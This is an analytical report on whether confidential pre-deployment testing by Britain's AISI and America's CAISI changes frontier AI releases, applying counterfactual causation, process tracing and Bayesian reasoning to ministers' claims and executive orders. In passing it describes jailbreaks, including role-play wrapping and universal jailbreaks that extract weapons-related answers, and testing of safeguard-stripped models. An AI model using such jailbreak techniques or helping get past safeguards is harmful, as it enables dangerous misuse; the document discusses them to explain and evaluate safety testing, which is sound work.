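# Did Confidential Government Testing Change an AI Release? Judging the Evidence

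## How governments test AI models in confidence and without a veto

Pre-deployment testing means testing an AI model before its developer makes it generally available. The companies that build the most capable models ("frontier models") run such tests themselves, and since 2023 the British and American governments have set up bodies to run them too. The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. Both need the developer's agreement to access a model before the public does. Both report their findings to the developer in private. A finding is any result that the tester passes on, such as a dangerous capability or a weakness in the model's protections. Neither body has a veto, which here means the testing body's own legal power to stop a release.

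A government test can therefore affect a release only through someone else's decision, normally the developer's. After reading a finding, the developer may add a protection, delay the launch, or give a few approved customers access before the public. It may also go ahead exactly as planned. Outsiders see the released product but seldom the finding, so it is fairly hard for them to judge from the evidence whether the testing changed anything.

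### The two institutes and their agreements

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began work in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute's account of its first year, reports that its staff had published results on four large language models, carried out several pre-deployment tests and begun joint testing with their American counterpart. They test whether a model could help someone planning a chemical, biological or cyber attack, whether it can act without human oversight, how it might affect society, for example through manipulation, and whether its safeguards are weak. Developers take part by choice, but in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden judge the British arrangement more institutionalized than the American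 one.

The American body originated in an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023. It was also called an AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI* dates its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to August 2024. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had by then renegotiated the older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson who described them as ongoing, with updated memoranda of understanding.

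In May 2026, NIST, the standards institute to which CAISI belongs, reported more than 40 completed evaluations in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Some were of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not name these models or say why they were unreleased, and a model may simply not have reached its launch date. The only effect on products that the announcement mentions is "voluntary product improvements".

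CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It has also had trouble keeping a director. One lasted a few days in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after some months. In the autumn of 2026 it was renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report uses the older abbreviation throughout.

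### One test, from access to decision

Testers examine both the model and its safeguards, the measures that limit harmful use. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, and install classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each request or answer and block those they classify as dangerous. A jailbreak is a way around these safeguards, such as wrapping a forbidden question in a long piece of role-play. Many jailbreaks work only on some questions, but a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests. Someone who has one can ask how to grow a dangerous virus, purify it and store it, and get an answer every time. Finding one matters to testers because a serious attack needs many answers.

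AISI's early account describes a test from start to finish, though the details may have changed since. Because a launch may be close, staff design their tests and draft the form of the report, including the kinds of claim it will contain, before the model arrives. They call this preregistration, and it leaves them less to improvise under pressure.

The developer then gives access, ideally to both the public version, with its safeguards in place, and a "helpful only" version, which does what the user asks without refusing. AISI also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). NIST confirmed that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers need this access because when a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, they learn something about its refusals but not whether it has the skill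 to help.

Testing each version produces different kinds of findings, which the developer can address in different ways. If the stripped-down model can plan an intrusion into a company's network, no small repair will remove that ability, so the developer has to decide who should have access to the model and with what protections. If a universal jailbreak works on the public version, the developer can retrain the refusals or adjust a classifier, and the testers can try again.

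During the test AISI's staff hold regular technical discussions with the developer's staff, who can tell them about internal results and planned safeguards. The depth of the test depends on what turns up. AISI described three tiers, which it presented as an aim rather than a settled practice:

| Tier | What the testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days; 1–2 weeks with checking and reporting |
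| Standard | Some manual work, new attack strategies, some expert probing | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert attack on the model, possibly trials with human users | Several weeks |

A surprising result at one tier triggers the next. Timing matters to the question of influence because a developer that receives a report two days before launch could still change a classifier setting or postpone the release, but could hardly retrain the model. AISI's staff were aware of this problem. They asked for enough time to report back before deployment, and they were considering doing most of the testing on an earlier "proxy" model similar enough to the final one. That would give the developer more time to respond, but the findings might not hold for the model it ships.

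AISI's formal role ends when it gives its report to the developer. Its staff wrote that the science was too young for their tests to serve as certification, so the tests have no pass mark. They hoped that developers would use the feedback to strengthen safeguards. Only the developer is in a position to know how it used the feedback and whether its own tests would have led it to do the same.

### What the governments keep secret

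Some of the secrecy is easy to explain. A published jailbreak helps anyone who wants to use it. A developer will not lend an unreleased product to a government that might disclose it to competitors, so AISI gives each company and testing exercise a code name and restricts information to staff who need it. The testers also withhold information from developers. AISI has sought guarantees that companies will not log its test questions, since a company that had them could prepare its next model for them. When AISI wrote its early account, it was still working out how to tell a developer about a finding that touched on national security.

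The British government goes further and declines to confirm which models AISI has tested. The institute had early access to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3, and in January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether it had also had early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. In the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 14 January, the minister Kanishka Narayan refused to give "a running commentary" on the models under test or on access to them, citing commercial and security sensitivities. He added that AISI aims to publish results where it can. Those sensitivities only weakly explain the refusal, because the question was about access before public release, and a yes or no would have exposed no jailbreak. A likelier motive, which the minister did not give, is that naming the companies that cooperate would also reveal those that do not, and AISI depends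 on companies' goodwill. Whatever the motive, outsiders cannot reliably tell which models have been tested.

Government testing in the United States became more secretive during 2026. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story and named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials behind the instruction. CAISI was to continue testing internally. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report, saying only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

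Senator Ted Budd responded to the report by writing to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In the letter of 26 June, released by the Office of Senator Budd (2026), he asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and show American businesses the weaknesses of Chinese models. He cited two CAISI publications, both evaluations of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models were already on the market. These evaluations are useful, but they don't help establish whether a confidential finding altered an American release, and ending the pause would not by itself provide that evidence. Later reporting supports the unnamed sources on the main point. According to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November 2026, CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress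 had been asking why since August.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

President Trump signed the order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, contains the full text with comments by CNAS researchers. Section 3 creates a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and setting the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service, decides which models cross it. Section 3 also creates a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get early access to it.

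The access lasts up to 30 days and comes before the model is released to the trusted partners, who receive it before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, which some in the industry thought too long. The scheme covers only cyber risks and excludes models that a company uses internally and does not plan to release. It has no procedure for resolving disagreements between a developer and the government over whether a model is covered. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so developers may not receive some findings and would be unable to act on them.

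James Sanders, one of the CNAS commentators, found the classified process unusual. He noted that evaluators often hide their test questions but routinely publish their methods and results, including for cyber risks. His colleague Daniel Remler could not see why the NSA, rather than CAISI, had the central role. The order gives CAISI no lead role, and the Commerce Department is only one of several bodies to be consulted. Four months later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check for mistakes. It also objected that companies hoping to become trusted partners had no published criteria to meet.

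The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not, but officials declined to release it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that most developers of open-source models had no preview. By early September a coalition of groups from left and right was calling for publication, and on 10 September CBS News found that the text was still unreleased. The large developers have therefore seen the terms on which the government may examine their models, but the public cannot check whether those terms are being followed.

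### A tester's veto and the other powers of government

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The accord that President Trump signed with six AI companies on 29 September 2026 did not create one either. It commits the companies to internal controls and outside auditors, but the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explained that the accord names no agency to supervise them and creates no government certification. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, observed that OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals for a data centre than for the models that will run in it.

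Ignoring the government can still hurt a developer, because other officials hold powers that the testers lack, most plainly in procurement. The Pentagon buys AI on a large scale, and after Anthropic declined to make its models available for "all lawful purposes", the government designated the company a supply-chain risk. Caleb Withers of CNAS cited that episode as a reason for developers to keep the government's "carrots and sticks" in mind even within a voluntary framework. Levi and colleagues advised their clients that the order contains no penalty for staying out, but that a company that does so may find it harder to win government contracts or to be chosen as a trusted partner.

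The government has other ways to influence a release. It can impose export controls, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials can also ask a company to wait, and such informal pressure is at issue in the reported delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission might pursue a company that breaks a public promise. Levi and colleagues note that Britain's data protection authority may expect a developer to consult it before a release that carries a high risk to individuals.

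These powers make it harder to tell whether a test influenced a release. An official who reads a CAISI finding may pressure the developer, in which case the test mattered even though the tester could compel nothing. But an official may also pressure a developer for reasons unrelated to any test, and a delay that follows will look much the same from outside. Testers have also been moving closer to those in power. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report on 12 October that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross, to whom Senator Budd had written.

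## What it means to say that testing changed a release

To say that government testing changed a release is to say that, without the testing, the developer would have released a different product, or the same one on a different day. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this kind of counterfactual claim in 1973. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that on his view a cause makes a difference to what happens, compared with what would have happened without it. For an AI release, counterfactual influence is the difference between the actual release and the one that would have happened without government testing.

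A test might change whether the developer releases the model, when, to whom (a staged release starts with a small approved group), with which safeguards, or how much it discloses about the model's weaknesses. It might change only one of these. Lewis took a similarly broad view in 2000, when he revised his theory of causation to cover how one event affects whether, when and how another occurs.

Such a broad definition includes trivial effects, such as a meeting with the testers that might move a launch from the morning to the afternoon. Lewis's critics made this objection using the example of a man who eats dinner and then drinks poison. The full stomach makes his death slower and more painful, but nobody would say that dinner killed him. A useful claim of influence should therefore include the outcome and the size of the change. Evidence could refute the claim that testing delayed the launch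 by nine days, but almost anything is compatible with the claim that testing "shaped" it.

### Three comparisons

People who disagree about the influence of testing sometimes have different alternatives in mind. Some philosophers hold that a causal claim is incomplete unless it specifies what the cause is being compared with. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. Stealing the cake made her ill compared with leaving the shop without it, but not compared with buying it.

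A release with government testing has at least three alternatives: a release with no test at all, a release after a test whose findings never reached the developer, and a release with no government contact of any kind. An invented case shows how far they can diverge. A developer plans a public launch on 1 June but agrees to wait for the government testers, who report a universal jailbreak on 8 June. It spends a week strengthening a classifier. Meanwhile an official in another department, who knows nothing of the test, asks the company to start with approved customers, and it agrees. If we could rerun history, we might see this:

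| Version of events (invented) | Launch | Classifier | First customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 15 June | Strengthened | Approved group |
| Findings never reached the developer | 8 June | Original | Approved group |
| No test at all | 1 June | Original | Approved group |
| No government contact of any kind | 1 June | Original | Everyone |

The counterfactual influence of the testing is the difference between what happened and what would have happened with no test, which is a two-week delay and a stronger classifier. Comparing the real release with the version in which the findings were lost separates the effect of the findings from the effect of waiting for them. The findings led to the stronger classifier and the second week of delay, while the first week was spent waiting for the testers to finish. Anyone who compared the real release with one that involved no government contact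 would also credit the testers with the staged release, which resulted from a phone call they had nothing to do with.

Even a comparison with "no test at all" depends on when we imagine the change happening. Lewis's method holds the past fixed until just before the imagined change. If we imagine that the testers cancelled on the morning they were due, any repair the developer had already made because it expected them (anticipatory influence) stays in place, so we don't count it as an effect of testing. To count it, we have to imagine that nobody ever arranged the test.

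A test can change a release even if the developer never sees the findings, and Executive Order 14409 leaves American officials room to withhold them. If an official asked for a delay without sharing the finding behind it, and the company agreed, the test would have changed the release, and the developer could truthfully say that it never saw a finding.

### When the company would have found the flaw anyway

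Developers attack their own models before launch, so a repair that follows a government report might have happened without it. If the company's team and the government testers independently find the same jailbreak in the same week, either discovery would have been enough to bring about the repair. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a related case, called preemption, one cause produces an effect before another cause can produce it. For example, government testers might report a jailbreak on Monday that the company's team would have found on Thursday. If the company fixes it because of the report, then the report caused the repair, even though the company would have made the repair without it.

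Courts regularly face this problem, and they usually ask whether the harm would have occurred "but for" the defendant's act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, English and American courts set that test aside when two wrongdoers each do enough to cause the harm, and they hold both liable. In cases of preemption, they hold liable the wrongdoer whose act took effect. This makes sense for courts because they have to assign responsibility, but a government deciding whether a testing institute is worth its budget needs to know what would be missing without it. If Thursday still falls before the launch and the repair would have been the same, nothing would be missing in this instance.

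A developer can truthfully say that a government tester found a flaw and that the developer fixed it as a result, even if the testing made no difference to the release. The statement correctly credits the tester with the discovery, but it doesn't establish whether the company's own team would have found and fixed the flaw without the tester.

Usually nobody can be sure what that team would have done without the government's testing, so it makes sense to speak of chances. Lewis also allowed that one event can cause another if the other would have been much less likely without it. If the company's team had a 70% chance of finding the jailbreak before launch, and the government report made the repair certain, the testing raised the chance of a repair by 30 percentage points. The contribution could be smaller if the team had neglected that kind of attack because it knew the government was looking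 for it.

Testing accelerates a repair when the company would otherwise have found the flaw later. In an example from philosophy, a forest burns in February instead of January because of heavy rain in December. Most people would say the rain caused the delay but not the fire. Similarly, a test that moves a repair from three weeks after launch to the day before has changed when the repair happened. The size of the effect depends on who would have used the unrepaired model during those three weeks. If the whole public would have been using a model with a known route to weapons advice, the effect is large. If only fifty vetted customers would have been using it, the effect may be negligible.

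To separate these cases, an investigator needs evidence about the company as well as the tester: which internal tests the company had yet to run, whether it already planned to try the same attack, and how long it had taken to find similar flaws in earlier models. Even a detailed government report is unlikely to contain much of this.

### Process tracing and its four tests

Political scientists often have to explain a single event that they cannot rerun, such as a war or a tax reform. They test causal claims within a single case by process tracing, which Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. James Mahoney divides the work into showing that the first event happened, that the outcome happened, and that the first caused the second. Even the first two can be difficult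 to show when testing is confidential. The British government will not confirm which models AISI has tested, and a change to a release is a departure from a plan that the developer may never have published.

The usual classification of evidence comes from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. A hypothesis predicts that certain traces will exist, and his *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory* grades each prediction by its certainty and its uniqueness. Certainty is how firmly the hypothesis implies the trace, and uniqueness is how far other explanations fail to predict it. Combining high and low values gives four tests.

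A hoop test has high certainty and no uniqueness. If a murder suspect was not in town on the day of the murder, he is innocent, but thousands of innocent people were in town too. For an AI release, one hoop is whether the testing came before the release. OpenAI's o1 model passes this test, because NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes joint testing by the American and British institutes before the release on 5 December 2024. CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek fail it, because those models were already on the market. Another hoop is whether the findings reached the developer in time to act on them. When the American institute signed its first agreements, NIST announced that the institute planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements. This shows that feedback was planned, but an investigator would still need to know what feedback the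 developer received before a particular launch.

A straw in the wind has little of either property. It makes a hypothesis somewhat more or less plausible but cannot settle anything alone. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a post about its collaboration with the two institutes, is an example. A company whose product had improved through testing might well publish such a post, but so might one that only wanted good relations with two governments. Van Evera considers most of the predictions investigators work with to be straws in the wind, though Collier adds that several together can provide important support.

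In a smoking-gun test, the prediction is unique but far from certain. Holding a smoking gun just after the shot strongly implicates a suspect, but someone seen without one may still be guilty. The AI counterpart would be a dated retest record showing that the testers reported a jailbreak, the developer then changed a classifier, and the same attack failed when the testers tried it again before launch. Such a record would be hard to explain if the finding had played no part. Its absence would prove little, since a developer could make the repair without inviting the testers back, and outsiders would seldom see the record anyway.

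Doubly decisive evidence is both certain and unique, like film from a bank's security camera that shows the robbers' faces. AISI's staff preregister their tests, and a developer could do something similar with its launch. Before receiving any findings, it would deposit a dated plan that stated the launch day, customers and safeguards, and listed the flaws its own team had found. If the release matched the plan, the findings had not changed the launch day, customers or safeguards. If the release departed from the plan exactly where a finding applied, and the company had not listed that flaw, there would be few other plausible explanations for the change.

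Ingo Rohlfing objects that the usual account of doubly decisive tests confuses uniqueness with contradiction. For example, the minutes of a meeting might record that executives postponed a launch "because of AISI's finding". Only the hypothesis of influence predicts those words, but they do not contradict the possibility that a shortage of computing power would have forced the same delay a day later. The minutes are therefore excellent evidence of why the executives acted, but much weaker evidence of what they would have done without the finding.

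A single piece of evidence is rarely doubly decisive, so investigators often try to get the same result by elimination. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse trainer is found dead. Hoop tests clear the two human suspects, one of them the trainer, and a few straws then point to the horse, which had kicked him. For a delayed release, the explanations to rule out would include the company's own discovery of the flaw, pressure from an official who had seen no finding, and ordinary commercial lateness. Side effects can also be evidence. Holmes noticed that some sheep had gone lame and inferred that the trainer had practised on them before trying to injure the horse. Similarly, if a developer had tightened a biology classifier just before launch, students might complain that the new model refused their homework questions. Those complaints would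 only be a straw, but nobody would have had a reason to plant them.

Collier warns against taking the labels rigidly. The knife found on the trainer is a smoking gun to an investigator who considers it extraordinarily odd, but a straw in the wind to one who considers it only somewhat unusual. Similarly, the retest record is a smoking gun to someone who doubts that the company already knew of the jailbreak, but closer to a straw in the wind to someone who thinks the company knew and wanted an outside check on its repair.

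### Likelihood ratios: an example with invented numbers

 

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, would avoid such disputes by dropping the four labels and estimating probabilities. They argue that support for a hypothesis is always a matter of degree, so the investigator should ask how probable the evidence would be if each rival explanation were true. The likelihood ratio is one of these probabilities divided by the other. Here it tells us how much more probable a piece of evidence is if testing changed the release than if it did not. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

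odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 3 to 7. Evidence that is equally probable whether or not the claim is true has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds.

Fairfield and Charman insist that when a source makes a statement, the evidence is the fact that the source said it. Suppose a president's adviser tells an interviewer that the president's public appeals persuaded Congress to pass a pension reform. The adviser would have little reason to say anything else if this were true, but would also have good reason to say it if the president's chief of staff had bribed the legislators. The investigator has to estimate how likely the adviser is to say this in each case, and cannot settle the adviser's reliability beforehand. Investigators should assess a developer's praise for a government tester in the same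 way.

The percentages in this example are invented. Before seeing any evidence, an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that testing changed a release. The developer then publicly credits the tester, which the observer considers 60% likely if the influence was real and 30% likely if it was not. The ratio of these likelihoods is 2, so the odds double from 3:7 to 6:7 and the probability rises to 46%. A dated retest record then comes to light. Given the credit, the observer considers such a record 40% likely if the influence was real and 5% likely if it was not. This ratio is 8, so the odds rise to 48:7 and the probability to 87%.

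| Evidence (invented figures) | Likely if influence was real | Likely if not | Ratio | Probability of influence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 30% |
| Developer credits the tester | 60% | 30% | 2 | 46% |
| A dated retest record as well | 40% | 5% | 8 | 87% |
| From 30% again: the institute is silent | 70% | 90% | 0.78 | 25% |

The retest record was less likely than the credit even if the influence was real, but it is much stronger evidence because it would be very unlikely if the influence was not real. The last row starts again from 30% and assumes only that the government institute publishes nothing about the release. Such silence is normal for confidential work, so it lowers the probability only to 25%. A developer's failure to credit the tester would lower it a little more, from 30% to 20%, because on the figures above that failure is 40% likely if the influence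 was real and 70% likely if it was not.

The result depends on the starting figure. An observer who began at 10% would reach 64% after the credit and the retest record, and one who began at 50% would reach 94%. Fairfield and Charman suggest trying several starting points, or reporting only the ratios and letting readers supply their own. They also propose expressing the ratios in decibels and treating about 30 decibels (1,000 to 1) as decisive. The credit adds 3 decibels and the retest record 9, for a total of 12, which is well short of that threshold even though 87% may sound high.

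The 5% in the table is the most doubtful figure, because "testing did not change the release" covers several different explanations. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a murder suspect's glove found at the scene. It is strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger, but weak if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it. Similarly, if the only serious alternative is that the company had already found the jailbreak and wanted the testers to check its fix, a retest record might be 30% likely even if testing had no influence. The ratio would then drop from 8 to 1.33, and the record would raise the probability that testing changed the release from 46% to only 53%.

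Fairfield and Charman concede that such numbers are partly arbitrary when the evidence is qualitative. The numbers are mainly useful for finding where people disagree. If two people agree on every figure except the 5%, they know they need to argue about the company's own testing. In *A Seminal Achievement*, Bennett (2022) relays a colleague's remark that the method makes transparent the judgements researchers had to make anyway.

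### Two statements that draw on one source

The easiest mistake to make with this arithmetic is to count the same information twice. Suppose that, after the developer's credit, a government official says that testing improved the product. If the official's statement also has a ratio of 2, it raises the probability from 46% to 63%. But if the official is only repeating the developer's post, the repetition is about equally likely whether or not the post was accurate, so its ratio is close to 1 and the probability should stay at 46%. Counting a post and three repetitions of it at 2 each would produce 87%, the same figure as the credit and the retest record together.

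The rule is to judge each new piece of evidence in light of the evidence already counted. Fairfield and Charman describe an informant who tells a story in December that a newspaper had printed in May. The interview cannot have influenced the article, but the informant may have read the article, so an investigator who has heard the story should be less surprised to find it in the newspaper. They suggest treating similar stories from similar sources as a single piece of evidence.

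The publicity about the 2025 tests poses this problem. NIST credited CAISI's research and evaluations with "concrete security improvements" and referred readers to posts by OpenAI and Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute welcomed the same two posts and also referred readers to them. For OpenAI's products, that makes one company post and two government pages that point to it, which should not be counted as three confirmations.

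The government pages may still add some evidence, because each institute knows what it reported and might have hesitated to endorse a false account of its own work. Suppose that, given the developer's post, an endorsement is 80% likely if the influence was real and 70% likely if it was not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.14, which raises the probability that the influence was real from 46% to 49%. This small increase mostly reflects stronger evidence that the testers found the flaw and the company repaired it, because the institutes have no special knowledge of what the company's own team would have found the following week.

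## What officials have said, and how much their testimony proves

Officials at the institutes know what they found and when they told the developer, so they are obvious people to ask whether testing changed a release. In Britain, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, has usually spoken for them. Some of his claims concern only what the government has learned, while stronger ones concern what developers have changed.

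### The minister's claims, October 2025 to April 2026

In October 2025 a member of Parliament asked how compulsory pre-deployment testing might affect the risk to the public. Narayan replied that AISI had tested over 30 models and found that AI capabilities were rising. He did not claim that any model had changed. He went further in December, when AISI published a report on trends in frontier AI. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* quotes him as saying that responsible development means working with companies to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". This describes what the government was trying to do and only implies that it had succeeded.

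On 10 February 2026 Narayan wrote that industry was using AISI's findings to strengthen safeguards, but did not say whether this happened before or after launch. On 23 February Narayan claimed only that AISI had deepened the government's understanding of security risks.

Two days later Narayan gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. In the uncorrected transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block an AI system that posed serious risks. Narayan mentioned the legal conditions on automated decision-making and said that most other regulation checks compliance after release. When she suggested that Britain had no prior approval regime for AI like the one for medicines, he answered that AISI could assess models before release and support developers' work in "mitigating risks pre-release".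 Later she told him that three regulators had each denied having the power to forbid a new AI product, and he again described AISI's work with companies rather than a power to block releases.

Between those two exchanges, Dame Chi Onwurah pointed out that testers had defeated the safeguards of every system in the December report. She asked Narayan whether he was confident that Britain could cope and whether he would put AISI on a statutory footing. He declined to call himself "deeply confident". He saw no reason to redesign the institute, because its access to unreleased models was unparalleled. Nobody on the committee asked him for an example of a changed release, he did not offer one, and nobody else in the transcript named a model that AISI's testing had altered.

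Narayan made his strongest claim on 28 April, in reply to a question about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. He wrote that AISI's findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment", which reduces the risk from the first day. The opening is almost identical to that of his 23 February answer, so officials probably drafted both from a standard text. Something may have happened in the nine weeks between the answers to justify the stronger claim, or someone in the department may just have improved the wording.

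### Which model, which change, compared with what?

The April answer makes the causal claim that findings lead to changes before launch, but it doesn't identify a release that an investigator could examine. It names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic only as companies whose models AISI has tested. The claim would be true if nearly every test had led to a repair, and arguably even if only two or three had.

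The kind of change is just as unclear. A developer might have retrained a model to change what it refuses, tightened a classifier or made some smaller adjustment. The answer doesn't cover launch dates or first customers, so it isn't evidence that testing delayed a release or restricted who received it.

The claim of "reducing the risk" also has no stated baseline. The baseline is presumably the model that the developer would have released without AISI's findings, but AISI's staff may not know whether the company would have found the flaw anyway.

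An example with invented figures shows how far the answer should change the view of an observer who starts out unsure. She gives a 30% chance that developers usually set AISI's findings aside, a 40% chance that they usually fix the flaws but would have found them before launch anyway, and a 30% chance that they usually fix flaws they would otherwise have missed. If developers ignored AISI, a minister would probably not write the April sentence, so she puts the chance of it at 20%. She puts it at 80% in each of the other two cases, because in both, officials would see AISI report a flaw and the developer fix it.

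After reading the answer, she should raise the probability that developers usually act on the findings from 70% to 90%, but the probability that the findings usually make a difference only from 30% to 39%. The April answer is therefore fairly good evidence that companies respond to AISI, but weak evidence that their products would have been worse without it.

### Why the number of tests says little about their effect

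The April answer also said AISI had tested over 30 models, the same figure Narayan had given six months earlier. Either the department reused an old number or "over 30" covers a wide range. CAISI counts more than 40 evaluations, but NIST's announcement gives that figure right after a sentence mentioning testing before release, assessment after release and other research, so a reader can't tell how many came early enough to affect a launch. The two totals aren't comparable either, because AISI's counts models and CAISI's counts evaluations, and a single model may undergo several.

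Even a precise count of evaluations would measure how much testing an agency did, not how often that testing improved a release. Suppose an agency completes 40 evaluations, 15 of them on models already on the market. Of the other 25, 12 turn up nothing that needs fixing and five end too late for the developer to respond. In five of the remaining eight, the company's own team had already found the flaw, so the agency has improved three releases. Another agency might improve six releases with only ten evaluations, but its published total would look much less impressive. These figures are invented, but the governments have published only the total number of evaluations completed.

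AISI's December report includes a figure about the products themselves. According to Computer Weekly, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. Safeguards improved while AISI was testing them, but we would expect that whether its findings helped or the companies improved their safeguards for their own reasons, so the trend is only weak evidence that the testing made a difference.

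### American officials and the word "approval"

British ministers want to show that voluntary testing gets results. The White House has had more reason to play down its influence, because the president promised in his executive order not to create a licensing system.

In July 2026 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 after further testing by CAISI. A White House official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Later that month, an official told CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases". The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cited that statement alongside reports that the administration would have to approve the companies that received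 early access to certain models.

An official can deny granting approvals and still have influenced a release. If the government asks a company to wait and the company agrees, the launch is delayed even though nobody granted or refused permission. Even if the decision belongs "entirely" to the company, government pressure can determine what it decides. These statements are therefore compatible with a large effect, a small one or none. They also don't show whether a CAISI finding, as opposed to pressure from other officials, played a part.

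Because the order rules out compulsory approval, an official would probably deny granting it whether or not the government had influenced the release, so the denial is very weak evidence either way. The officials also spoke anonymously, which makes it hard for a congressional committee to question them about what they meant.

### Dodds's challenge over Grok

On 20 May 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said in the House of Commons that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. She asked Narayan whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. According to the official record, carried by Westminster Brief, he replied that the law already made a number of those cases illegal, and that the government would enforce it robustly and was discussing further policy. He did not say whether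 AISI had tested Grok before its release.

The harm was probably outside AISI's main work. Computer Weekly's account of the December report covers cyber attacks, software engineering, biology and chemistry, autonomy, and the strength of safeguards, but doesn't mention sexualised images. The boundary isn't entirely clear, because testers who study safeguards could in principle check whether a model refuses to make such images, and Narayan had told the human rights committee that AISI helped the government understand risks to children.

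The minister left out facts needed to judge what the episode shows about AISI's influence. If AISI never had early access to Grok, the images are evidence of a gap in a voluntary system, but not of what effect AISI's findings have. If AISI tested only for weapons and cyber risks, it may have had no chance to notice the problem. The episode would be strong evidence against Narayan's April claim only if AISI had told xAI that its image safeguards were weak and xAI had released the product unchanged.

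A few moments later, in reply to another member, Narayan said that AISI had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models. If xAI is one of those companies, this gives some support to Dodds's assumption that AISI had looked at Grok. But "engaged" could mean no more than a meeting. Narayan's April answer did not name xAI among the companies whose models AISI had tested, and in January he refused to give a running commentary when asked about access to models from xAI and other companies.

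### How far to trust official witnesses

Ministers and officials are unlikely to have invented the changes altogether. AISI's staff know what they found and talk to the developers during testing. A British minister who knowingly misleads Parliament is expected to resign, and employees of both the institute and the companies would know if the April answer were false.

That rule deters false statements much better than vague ones. If Narayan had said that AISI's findings led a particular company to tighten a particular classifier before launch, a single document might have proved him wrong. It is hard to imagine a document that could disprove his claim of "tangible changes". He may have had a good reason to be vague, since naming a weak safeguard could embarrass a company whose cooperation AISI needs. But he was much less likely to be proved wrong on a vague claim, so his willingness to make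 it is weaker evidence that it is true.

Officials also have budgets and a policy to defend. Narayan has tended to praise AISI when asked whether testing should be compulsory or who can block a release. If voluntary testing already changes products, the case for new legal powers is weaker. He would therefore have wanted to claim that testing changes products even if the effect were small, though this doesn't make the claim false.

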